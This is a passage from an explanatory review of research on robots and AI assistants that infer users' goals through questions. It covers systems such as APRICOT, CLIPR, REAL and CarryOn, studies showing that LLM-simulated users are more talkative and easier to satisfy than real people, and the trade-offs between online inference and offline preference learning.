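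*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) builds most of these steps into a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot watches a user do this a couple of times, and a language model writes several preferences that would explain what the robot saw. The robot then asks yes-or-no questions. To interpret an answer, a language model plays a user with each preference in turn, as in the 2024 role-play system, but here the calculation gives a true likelihood.

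APRICOT stops asking when one plan would do nearly as well as any other, averaged over the preferences that remain possible. Suppose a user may want either drinks or dairy products on the top shelf. If only milk is left to put away, the answer makes no difference, so the robot doesn't ask.

To turn a preference for the top shelf into coordinates for the arm, the planner tries positions on the shelf and checks them for collisions against a three-dimensional scan of the fridge. If no position works, a language model revises the plan. The robot replans after putting away each item, in case something has moved.

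In 100 simulated test cases, APRICOT inferred a preference equivalent to the correct one 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. This was the best result among the methods compared. The simulated fridge required no camera, so errors in visual perception can't explain the failures in the other 42% of cases.

Some preferences are about how a robot moves. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) turns a user's words into rules for particular situations, and then into numerical preferences for speed, route length and distance from people. Participants judged the rules and explanations, but the robot did not drive according to the numbers during the study. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* combined participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm. By the end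 of the corrections, the system had learned the intended reward.

### CLIPR: rules from a short conversation

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) focus on the first step, working out what the user wants. Their system, CLIPR ("Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning"), writes rules that a robot can reuse.

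CLIPR starts with ten or eleven example requests. Each comes with a list of possible actions but doesn't indicate which one the user would prefer. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about them. It stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten exchanges. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". For every later request, a model uses the rules to pick an action from a list.

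CLIPR stores the rules and can revise them. After every 10 or 25 decisions, depending on the task, it compares its latest accuracy with its average so far. If accuracy has dropped by more than 1.5 standard deviations, CLIPR uses a language model to decide whether to examine the mistakes, and the model may ask the user a question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last revision.

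This check protects the rules against bad advice. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the program rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. But the check can also block a revision that reflects a real change of mind. Suppose a user chose something with dairy in eight of the 40 decisions made under the current rules, then gives up dairy. A "no dairy" rule might correct the program's three latest mistakes, but it contradicts the eight earlier choices, so the program rejects it. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same and designed the revisions to correct misunderstandings.

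The limit of ten exchanges also does not cover all of the user's work. After each decision, CLIPR needs feedback on whether the decision was right and, if not, what the user would have preferred. In the main experiments, this feedback came from the datasets.

The tests covered kitchen requests, tidying a house and fetching objects. In each test, a language model played a user with a fixed profile. The table shows how often each method chose the user's preferred action, averaged over four language models.

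| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| Examples with the right answers in the prompt | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| TidyBot: rules written from labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| CIPHER: learns from every correction (better of two versions) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE: asks questions and keeps the transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
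| Examples without answers | 54.9% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Introspective planning: uses explanations of plans people chose | 51.1% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

The comparison with GATE, the method from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, is the most relevant to written goals. Both systems question the user, but GATE acts on the raw transcript, while CLIPR first condenses it into rules. CLIPR did better by 7 to 19 percentage points, but it could also revise its rules during the test. GATE got 15 turns to compensate, but no feedback on its decisions, so writing the rules down may account for only part of the difference.

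The low scores for tidying come partly from the test. Each request offered eight places for an object, and only one counted as correct, even if annotators had also accepted others. The profile contained a separate preference for each kind of object, too many to cover in ten exchanges.

### How far the rules carry over

Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people, who first answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR then made choices in 14 situations like those it had learned from and 41 that differed. Some of the 41 added guests or unfamiliar foods, and others took place outside the kitchen but depended on the same kinds of preference.

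CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of the familiar situations and 87.3% of the new ones. The new situations were easier to guess, so the higher score doesn't mean the rules worked better there. In a separate test with simulated users, a model that knew nothing about the user got 55.4% of the familiar situations right and 78.7% of the new ones. GATE scored 69.5% and 85.3% with the same 30 people, so CLIPR's lead shrank from 14.5 points in familiar situations to 2 in new ones, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. The rules still worked in new situations, but the transcript was about as useful there.

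These experiments also tested whether one language model could use rules written by another. It often could, and sometimes did better than with its own. This is useful for a household robot, because its owner wouldn't have to answer the same questions again after a software update changed the robot's language model. The experiments didn't test whether rules learned in the kitchen help with tidying or fetching, since each of those datasets had its own user profile.

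All of CLIPR's tests used text and a list of actions, so none of its mistakes came from a robot's camera or arm. But even in text, a model can fail to match a rule to an object. In an example from the paper's appendix, the rules forbid caffeinated drinks after lunch, and the user asks for a drink at 3 p.m. The choices are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. The model picks the iced tea, partly because it is "non-caffeinated style". Ordinary tea contains caffeine, so all three drinks break the rule. A robot in a kitchen could look for juice or ask the user, but CLIPR has to pick one of the listed actions.

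### A robot that sees images and a user that reads codes

In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to use a camera to find objects and to ask about unclear requests. Their system, REAL, has the locations of the furniture but no list of the objects on it. A model that processes images and text decides whether to go to a table, walk around it, pick something up or ask a question. If the robot is searching for a clock, a vision program numbers every clock in the image, and the robot can then pick up "number 2". The numbers apply only to the latest image.

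Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the user in both training and testing. Its profile contained a vague instruction, such as to fetch an eating utensil from the sink, and the objects' positions at the start and end of the task. The profile identified objects by codes such as "_4004e25c", while the robot received only images. If the robot asked whether the user meant the wooden chopsticks, Gemini could not connect the question to a code or determine whether the robot had already found the right object.

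To fix this mismatch, the researchers had the simulator check which objects were in view after every action and give Gemini each one's code, category and description, such as "a pair of wooden chopsticks with red tips". Gemini was not allowed to mention the codes or reveal the target's location. It could name the target only after the robot had seen it, just as a person who has forgotten what is in the sink might recognise the right utensil when the robot describes it.

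The list comes from the simulator, so the simulated user has more accurate information about the scene than the robot does. If the robot mistakes a fork for a spoon, the list given to Gemini still includes the fork. With a physical robot, the researchers showed the human user the live camera image instead.

REAL uses its description of the goal for a single task and doesn't store the user's preferences for the next one. After every step, it rewrites a short summary of what it has done, what it plans to do and what comes next. It doesn't reread the whole conversation, so the summary has to include answers such as "the white one".

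### Results in simulation

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate successful runs. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress and useful questions. The table shows success rates in a house not used in training. In the first two kinds of task, the robot moved an object to another piece of furniture.

| Model | Similar furniture | Similar furniture and objects | Doors to open or close | Unclear requests |
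|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| After imitation | 45.8% | 30.4% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 33.9% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no extra training | 81.9% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.1% | 30.4% | 47.9% | 52.3% |

Mi and colleagues emphasise that their model beat the commercial ones on unclear requests. There were 65 of these tasks, so it succeeded in only two more than Gemini 3 Pro, which was well ahead on the other three kinds. The stronger evidence for the training is the rise from 1.5% to 56.9%, which made a small model about as good at these tasks as much larger ones. (Stronger commercial models have come out since.)

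The trained model failed in 53 of the 100 runs the researchers examined. In 25 of these failures, the robot confused one object with another. In 17 it left out a necessary action, and in 9 it lost track of what it had done. In one run, the user asked for a white alarm clock and the robot took a blue one, which is an error of perception. In another, the user asked for a "timekeeping device" when there were several on the desk, and the robot took one without asking which one the user meant. In a third, the robot went back and forth between two desks until it ran out of steps.

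It isn't always clear which kind of error has occurred. In the training runs, 94.3% of failures ended with the robot correctly moving the wrong object, which the researchers attribute to weak vision. But a robot can move the wrong notebook either because it can't tell two notebooks apart or because it never asked which one the user wanted.

### Results on a physical robot

The same trained model then controlled a two-armed robot on wheels. A separate model, trained on 980 recordings of people operating the robot remotely, carried out the arm movements. The robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. It completed every task with similar furniture and objects and 80% of tasks with doors, but only 55% of tasks with unclear requests.

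It also asked the fewest questions when requests were unclear, which is where it needed them most. It averaged 0.55 questions per trial for unclear requests, compared with 0.90 for doors and 0.70 for similar objects, so it must have asked nothing in at least 45% of the trials with unclear requests.

Only two of the 13 failures came from misreading the scene. The rest came from failed arm movements, running out of time or questions the robot failed to ask, and the researchers don't give separate counts for these. In tests of single movements, the arms always succeeded in closing a door or putting an object on a desk. They picked up an object 89.2% of the time, put one in a microwave 74.2% of the time and opened a door 63.3% of the time. If these chances were independent, a robot that had to open a microwave, pick up some bread, put it inside and close the door would succeed at the first attempt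 about 42% of the time, even if it understood the user perfectly.

Mi and colleagues also had a real person answer the robot's questions in 50 simulated tasks with unclear requests. The robot succeeded in 27, compared with 29 when Gemini answered, mainly because some of the person's replies didn't fully distinguish the right object from similar ones.

### When to look again instead of asking

A robot may be uncertain because it hasn't seen enough, in which case the user may not be able to help. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) built a system that chooses whether to move its camera, ask a question or select an object. They tested it on a robot arm in nine scenes with books and boxes. They compared it with two methods that asked questions without moving the camera and one that simply guessed.

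In one scene, the user wanted a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. One fixed-camera method prompted the user to choose between objects it could see. The user chose one, and the robot selected the wrong box. Liu and Yang's system detected that the tablets were missing and kept searching until it found them.

Their system selected the right object in all nine scenes, while each of the questioning methods did so in seven. It asked three questions in total, compared with eight and nine for the others, but moved its camera 32 times, including 16 times to find the first volume of a book. Each method had only one trial per scene, so these results are weak evidence of reliability. But the tablets show a weakness of any method that considers only the user's goals. The robot could be certain that the user wanted digestive tablets and still be unable to identify the right box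 from what it could see.

### Remembering a user between requests

People often make vague requests because they expect a helper to know them. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses a person's history to interpret requests such as "help me with the laundry". It compares the tasks people do themselves with those they give to the robot. It stores each task as a set of ratings for demands such as bending, lifting and memory, so its lasting record of the user's preferences is numerical. A language model suggests several ways to help, and the system ranks them by how well they fit the situation and the ratings.

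In 29 of 30 trials with recorded videos of someone at home, at least one of the system's top two suggestions was suitable. The suggestions took about a minute to generate, and some were impossible, such as putting detergent on top of a washing machine that had a dryer stacked on it. In the test with a physical robot, members of the research group played the people, so the study doesn't show how well the system infers ordinary users' goals.

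*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores preferences in words and updates them on a physical robot. If someone says they are vegetarian, a language model adds this to their profile. The model is instructed not to store passing wishes, such as not wanting meat today. A new preference replaces the old one immediately, whereas CLIPR would first check it against earlier decisions. Immediate replacement suits someone whose diet has changed, but it gives less protection against a misheard remark.

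In one test, the researchers told the robot about a user's diet, restarted it and then asked only for a sandwich. It chose all 24 steps correctly. After they changed the diet in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly. A sandwich took three or four steps, so the four mistakes could have spoiled up to four of the six to eight sandwiches.

CarryOn also keeps a written record of where things are and corrects it when the camera shows otherwise. In one run, a vegetarian user asked for food, and the record listed a carrot under a pink lid. The robot lifted the lid, found meat, corrected the record and served nothing.

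The researchers tested the arm separately from the choice of steps. The arm hit an obstacle placed in its way in all 20 trials without a collision check and in none with one. In another test, someone took an object out of the gripper and put it somewhere else. The arm finished the task in 3 of 20 trials without a recovery procedure and in 18 with an improved one. Neither the collision check nor the recovery procedure gave the robot new information about what the user wanted.

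## How simulated users differ from people

In most of the experiments so far, a language model played the user. The results apply to real users only if the model behaves much as a person would. Two studies from early 2026 tested this by giving people and language models the same tasks.

### The same errands for people and models

Both studies used τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. A customer, normally played by a language model, receives a brief, such as returning an air purifier, and chats with an agent that can look up and change orders. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up as it should.

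*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people in the United States play the user. Three different groups each worked through all 165 airline and retail tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. The study also had 31 language models play the user in the same tasks.

When the agent in the air purifier task asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, gave the same details in a full sentence and added, unprompted, that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. The table shows how common such differences were.

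| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also sounded very similar and rarely complained. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while the customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number.

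Customers like these are easier to help. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The researchers combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator resembled people. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, as GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

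Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the task was complete. The automatic database check often disagreed with participants too, who considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures.

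The participants were playing a part, so they may have been more patient or less careful than someone who really wants a refund. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the part well. In a trial with 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If GPT-5 tended to reject conversations with curt or confused participants, these figures understate how much real customers differ from simulated ones.

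### A better match for some people than for others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four tasks from a pool of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent.

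The researchers chose the 18 tasks by having GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then picking three tasks at each level of success from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They then measured how far the success rate with people differed from the simulated rate at each level. The mismatch in the table is the average of these gaps for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average mismatch with simulation |
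|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but it did between the American groups, and that gap grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. The analysis accounted for education and experience with AI, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because every speaker of one dialect was White and every speaker of the other was Black.

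Part of the mismatch would have appeared even with perfect simulators. On tasks where the simulated success rate was 0%, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some of the tasks that looked hardest had failed every run by chance. This effect can't explain the gap between the American groups, because they drew on the same 18 tasks.

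Changing the model that played the customer also changed the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many papers report smaller differences as evidence that one method is better than another.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of those with people. Failures with people more often began with something the customer had misunderstood, left out or got wrong. A robot that infers goals has to handle these problems, and simulated users produce too few of them.

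### A simulator with a favourite

A developer might try to avoid these problems by checking a simulator's quality before using it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such checks work. They had a language model replay each user from real sessions in which people had agents build things such as apps and games. They then changed the simulator's set-up to introduce ten faults, one at a time. One made it stop early, another made it accept broken work, and another made it excuse one particular agent's errors.

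Three existing sets of quality checks detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed the simulator that favoured one agent. Simulators that accepted broken work tended to get higher overall scores, perhaps because they are polite and stay on topic.

Favouritism is hard to detect because each conversation can look normal, and it shows only when someone compares how the simulator treats different agents. Zhou and colleagues therefore rank the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seem, and compare this with a ranking based on real users. Their checks detected all ten faults, including favouritism, which lowered the agreement between the rankings by 0.04. One of the older sets of checks showed a fall of 0.03, which did not count as a detection. The new score separated biased from unbiased sets of conversations almost perfectly when biased conversations replaced all of the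 favoured agent's normal ones, but it did little better than chance when they replaced a tenth.

Simulated users can also fail to tell good results from bad ones when no fault has been planted. In one replay, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If a simulated shopper made the same mistake, the experiment would show no difference between a robot that found the right flour and one that only described it.

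### What is known about household robots

These studies cover customer service and computer work. No one seems to have run a comparable study for household robots, with hundreds of people and many simulators doing the same tasks.

The nearest example is *COOPERA* (2025), in which a simulated robot watches a simulated resident at home over several days and works out how to help. When six people took the resident's place, the robot's success rate changed by no more than 2 percentage points in any of the four settings. This is encouraging, but participants could only choose from objects and movements the software showed them. They couldn't do the things most likely to confuse a robot, such as mumbling, changing the subject or acting in a way the designers hadn't foreseen.

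*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on this small check. It uses the same simulated residents to train and test a robot that decides when to ask questions, and cites the earlier evidence that the residents have recognisable personalities and realistic routines. That evidence doesn't cover how people answer a robot's questions. In PACT, the simulated resident answers from a hidden record of what it wants, so the robot never encounters someone who hasn't decided what they want.

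### A wrong score and a wrong belief

An unrealistic external user simulator causes an evaluation error, meaning that the experimenter misjudges how well the robot works. The error can also affect comparisons between robots. A simulated user who volunteers everything at the start makes good questions look less valuable than they are. One who answers each question in full, careful sentences makes them look more valuable than they are, because a real user's reply may be so short that the robot has to ask again.

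An unrealistic internal user model causes an inference error, in which the robot misunderstands the person in front of it. Suppose the woman with the gluten allergy wants a cake. The robot has seen xanthan gum in her cupboard and estimates a 60% probability that she wants a gluten-free one. When it asks which flour to buy, she is on the phone and says "whatever is easiest", meaning whichever gluten-free brand is nearest.

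The robot scores this reply by having a language model play the user with each goal. Playing someone who needs gluten-free flour, the model would almost always mention that need when asked about flour, so it gives her reply a probability of 1 in 2,000. Playing someone who wants an ordinary cake and has no special requirement, it gives the same reply a probability of 1 in 50. The robot therefore treats the reply as 40-to-1 evidence for the ordinary cake and lowers the probability of the gluten-free cake from 60% to about 4%.

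If real people with her allergy give such answers 1 time in 100, because they are busy or tired of explaining, the reply is only 2-to-1 evidence against the allergy, and the correct probability that she has it is 43%. With the payoffs used earlier (10 points for the right flour, 0 for the wrong flour and minus half a point for each question), the robot should ask again. But it estimates the probability at 4%, so it expects 9.6 points from wheat flour and buys it.

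(All of these numbers are invented, but the reply has three words, and on τ-bench people were 29 times as likely as GPT-4o to write a turn that short.)

The model's bias against short answers caused the mistake because it was larger for one goal than for the other. If the model had underestimated the probability of "whatever is easiest" tenfold under both goals, the ratio would have been right and so would the belief. Simulated users who volunteer information are likely to cause such uneven errors, since they have more to volunteer when their goal is unusual.

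More conversation doesn't necessarily help. Let $P_g$ describe how real people with goal $g$ reply, and $Q_g$ how the internal user model expects them to reply. If $g$ is the true goal and $g'$ a wrong one, the average evidence from a reply is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{Q_g(u)}{Q_{g'}(u)}\right] = D(P_g \,\|\, Q_{g'}) - D(P_g \,\|\, Q_g)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare beliefs. The right-hand side is positive if people with the true goal talk more like the model's version of that goal than like its version of the wrong one. If a reticent person with an allergy sounds more like the model's idea of an ordinary baker, it is negative. Each further reply in the same style then makes the robot more confident of the wrong cake, on average.

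Few experiments measure inference error directly, but *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) comes close. It tested programs that infer someone's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, first with GPT-4o as the participant and then with 30 people. GPT-4o did not accurately simulate what people did, and its writing and judgments showed hints of bias and a lack of depth.

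An internal model may also have to predict whether the user will catch a mistake, as REVOIR's does when it estimates the value of a correction. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested language models on a similar prediction. In an earlier experiment, people had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The model that came closest to their rates of reliance was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, only a little better than the 27.2 points from guessing the overall human average every time. These were older open-weight models, and newer ones may do better.

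### When related models play every part

The formula also shows why a robot can look better than it is when the same language model serves as both the test user and the robot's internal user model. If the prompts are equivalent, $P_g$ equals $Q_g$ by construction, so the second divergence is zero and the evidence can't favour a wrong goal on average. Such a test can still reveal problems with the robot's questions, candidate goals or plans, but it can't show whether the robot's user model matches how people talk.

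Using a judge from the same model family as the simulated user and the internal model adds to the problem. Suppose a language model associates "keep breakfast simple" with toast. It produces the phrase as a simulated user whose profile specifies toast, infers toast from the phrase as the internal model, and rates toast a sensible response as the judge. Agreement among the three doesn't show whether a person who says this might want an omelette with only one pan to wash.

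Several of the systems described earlier used a version of this arrangement, including REVOIR on the breakfast tasks. Human ratings of GOOD's baskets provided an independent check on the judge, but the conversations people rated were with a simulated shopper.

Judges can also give simulated users higher scores than people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored simulated users at 0.851 out of 1 for quality and human reference dialogues at 0.772. Much of the gap came from conversation length, since the scoring rewarded follow-up questions and many of the human dialogues were short. The two were almost equal on clarity and awareness of context. A developer who chose a simulator by its overall score would still favour longer, more talkative conversations.

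The checks designed by Zhou and colleagues also have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the real users' profiles and labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, and the simulator with the highest overall score used Claude Sonnet 5. That simulator may well be the best of the six they compared, but a judge from another company would make the result more convincing.

### Changing the model or its training

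One remedy is to use different models for the user, the robot and the judge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did this for the user and the robot in their question-answering tests. In *COOPERA*, the robot and the simulated resident normally used models from the same family. Replacing the robot's model with a smaller one from another family lowered the robot's success in all four settings, by 2 to 8 points. This is some evidence that sharing a family raises the robot's success, but the drop may instead be due to the replacement's smaller size.

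Using several models to simulate users protects against the quirks of any one model, but not against faults they share. The 31 simulators on τ-bench came from many companies, and most of the general-purpose ones made the agent look too good. Companies train their models to be helpful and clear, which probably affects how all of them play a customer.

Training a simulator on what real users write should address that habit more directly, but the results so far are disappointing. UserLM-8B, which was trained to write the user's side of real chats, scored 62.0 for resemblance to people on τ-bench, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes took the wrong role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Three other models trained to behave like people also scored below GPT-4o. The agent succeeded less often with these four simulators than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators'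 trouble following their instructions rather than to realistic behaviour.

MIMESIS-9B, another trained simulator, came last of the six that Zhou and colleagues compared. It scored 82 out of 100 for how closely its simulated users, as a group, behaved like real ones, about the same as higher-ranked simulators. But it scored only 61 for keeping to the goals, requirements and manner of the particular person it was playing. It also had less information, since it saw the agent's messages but not the files the agent had made.

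All five specialised simulators are small, and those whose names give a size have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model with the same kind of training might therefore both sound like a person and stay consistent with that person's goal. An internal user model's task is easier because it only has to score one reply at a time, but its scores must still depend on the stated goal.

### Making simulated users more difficult

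Prompts can make a simulated user less helpful without reliably making it more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested GPT-5-mini with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. The model became less polite, which brought it closer to people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its turns, compared with 6% for people, and showed less emotion than before. Its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

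Seshadri and colleagues tried much smaller changes, with mixed results. Limiting the simulated customer's politeness reduced the mismatch by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the mismatch by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans. People differ from one another as well as from the model, so there may be no single prompt that suits everyone.

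Difficult simulated users are still useful for stress tests. REVOIR's tests with dismissive users, for example, showed that it could cope with people who won't answer. A more demanding test would use inattentive simulated users, who answer readily and then approve a basket with the wrong flour in it. Zhou and colleagues' planted fault shows that a simple instruction can make a simulator do this. There seems to be no published test of a goal-inferring robot with such users, although real people accepted faulty recommendations in Zheng and colleagues' study. The test wouldn't show how often the robot fails in practice unless someone also measured how often real people are that careless.

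### Where simulation is good enough

Simulated users are useful in practice because developers could not recruit a new group of people for every new prompt. The 31 models on τ-bench produced about 15,000 conversations, compared with 495 from people. Developers can also rerun a simulation overnight after each change to a robot, with the same users and the same kitchen, whereas people can get bored or learn the task.

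Many conclusions also don't depend on fine details of the user's behaviour. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents do better when a simulated person can clarify, give feedback and take control. When the researchers replaced the model simulating the person on 60 tasks, the conversations changed measurably, but the person's involvement still helped. This shows that the result wasn't specific to one simulator, but not that it holds for real people.

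Simulation can also rank agents roughly correctly. Using the best simulator for this purpose, Zhou and colleagues ranked nine agents, and their ranking matched the one from real users on about 30 of the 36 pairs. That is accurate enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between two close competitors. Similarly, GOOD's large lead over its baseline in the household is more likely to hold for real users than the small differences between its two versions.

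*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* therefore recommends simulating broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. A fairly small human study can show whether simulation has seriously misled the researchers. At a success rate of 64%, a hundred independent conversations give a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect the 14-point inflation found on τ-bench. Confirming that one robot is 3 points better than another would take thousands of conversations.

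An internal user model needs a different check, which doesn't require a robot. Researchers could assign people goals, ask them a robot's questions and record their answers. They could then measure how often the model rates those answers as most probable under the assigned goal, and whether it does worse for people who say little. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, but with reworded goals instead of real replies.

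## What is saved in data and what is paid in questions and computing

Checking an internal user model against real replies requires data from people, and online inference is attractive mainly because it needs so little. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* presents GOOD as combining the adaptability of offline preference learning with the data efficiency of online learning. GOOD needs very little data about its users, but it requires more questions and computing in exchange, and it is harder to establish whether it matches a preference-trained model.

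### How much data the offline route needs

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with hundreds to a few thousand human comparisons per task. Language models needed tens of thousands of human judgments, both for writing summaries (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and for following general instructions (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) needed far fewer for robots, but only because designers had already chosen the features.

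The offline route has since grown, and it relies less on human judges. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects, covering 21 kinds of robot. (Two rival models used 300,000 and 100,000 recordings.) They didn't ask anyone for new preference judgments. Instead, a program built the comparisons in three ways:

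- It paired a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task.
- It paired recordings of two different tasks and marked the one that fitted the instruction as better.
- It played part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its own work, and marked that version as worse.

*Robometer* tested how well its model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. When a robot arm practised one task using the model's rewards, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. These results weaken the argument that preference datasets are too expensive to collect, though *TrustRoboReward* (2026) still describes the lack of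 general reward models as a limit on large-scale reinforcement learning for robots.

These comparisons contain no information about a particular person's wishes. If the instruction was to pour flour into a bowl, pouring wheat flour counts as a success even if the user needs gluten-free flour. But the reward model takes the instruction as an input, so a developer could use both methods together. An assistant could infer the user's need from conversation and add it to the instruction, and the offline model could then judge whether the arm poured from the right bag.

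### What the comparison leaves out

Online inference also depends on a lot of training data that other people collected. Laidlaw and colleagues say the dominant way to make a general AI assistant is to train a model on text, fine-tune it, and then apply RLHF or a variant of it. GOOD runs on commercial models from OpenAI, and REVOIR used a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Ma and colleagues didn't have to gather preference judgments about cakes, but the model that proposes their candidate goals already reflects a lot of human judgment about what makes an answer helpful.

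That earlier training may even work against online methods. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking a clarifying question or hedging. If so, online methods partly restore, at run time, behavior that offline training removed.

The two approaches also usually have different aims. Offline training shapes how a model behaves towards everyone, while online inference estimates what one person wants today. A household robot needs both. Its offline training should cover rules such as not leaving the gas on, so that users don't have to state them when the robot asks an open-ended question about their preferences.

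None of the GOOD papers includes a preference-trained baseline, so the claim that GOOD matches offline learning's flexibility remains untested. A direct test would train a model on judgments from many shoppers, then compare it with GOOD on the same new shoppers. The closest test so far is the breakfast experiment in which REVOIR outscored Reflection-DPO. But Reflection-DPO learned from only 12 simulated users, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model trained on many human judgments would do.

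### Minutes and tokens

The 2025 experiments with GOOD recorded how long each complete run took. The table gives the averages in minutes.

| Method | Grocery, GPT-4.1-mini | Grocery, o4-mini | Household, GPT-4.1-mini | Household, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no list of goals | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GOOD, pairwise | 5.6 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 19.5 |
| GOOD, prompted | 7.7 | 43.1 | 16.5 | 54.2 |

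The simulated user's replies are part of these times, and a person would probably take longer to type them.

A longer list of candidate goals should add more to the bill than to the delay, because the program sends its pairwise comparisons in parallel batches. A list of $n$ candidates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and GOOD compares 30% of them. At that rate, 10 candidates take about 14 calls to the language model, 20 take 57 and 40 take 234, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the calls.

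The prompted version was slower in every column, even though it compares no pairs. It asks the model separately whether to remove each candidate, then asks once more for the best one. With seven candidates or fewer, this takes more calls than comparing 30% of the pairs and pruning the list in a single call. The 2026 revision of *Open-Universe Assistance Games* points to another cause. GOOD usually goes through more rounds than the baselines, and the prompted version goes through the most. The longest runs also used o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning even for small questions, such as whether to keep a goal on the list.

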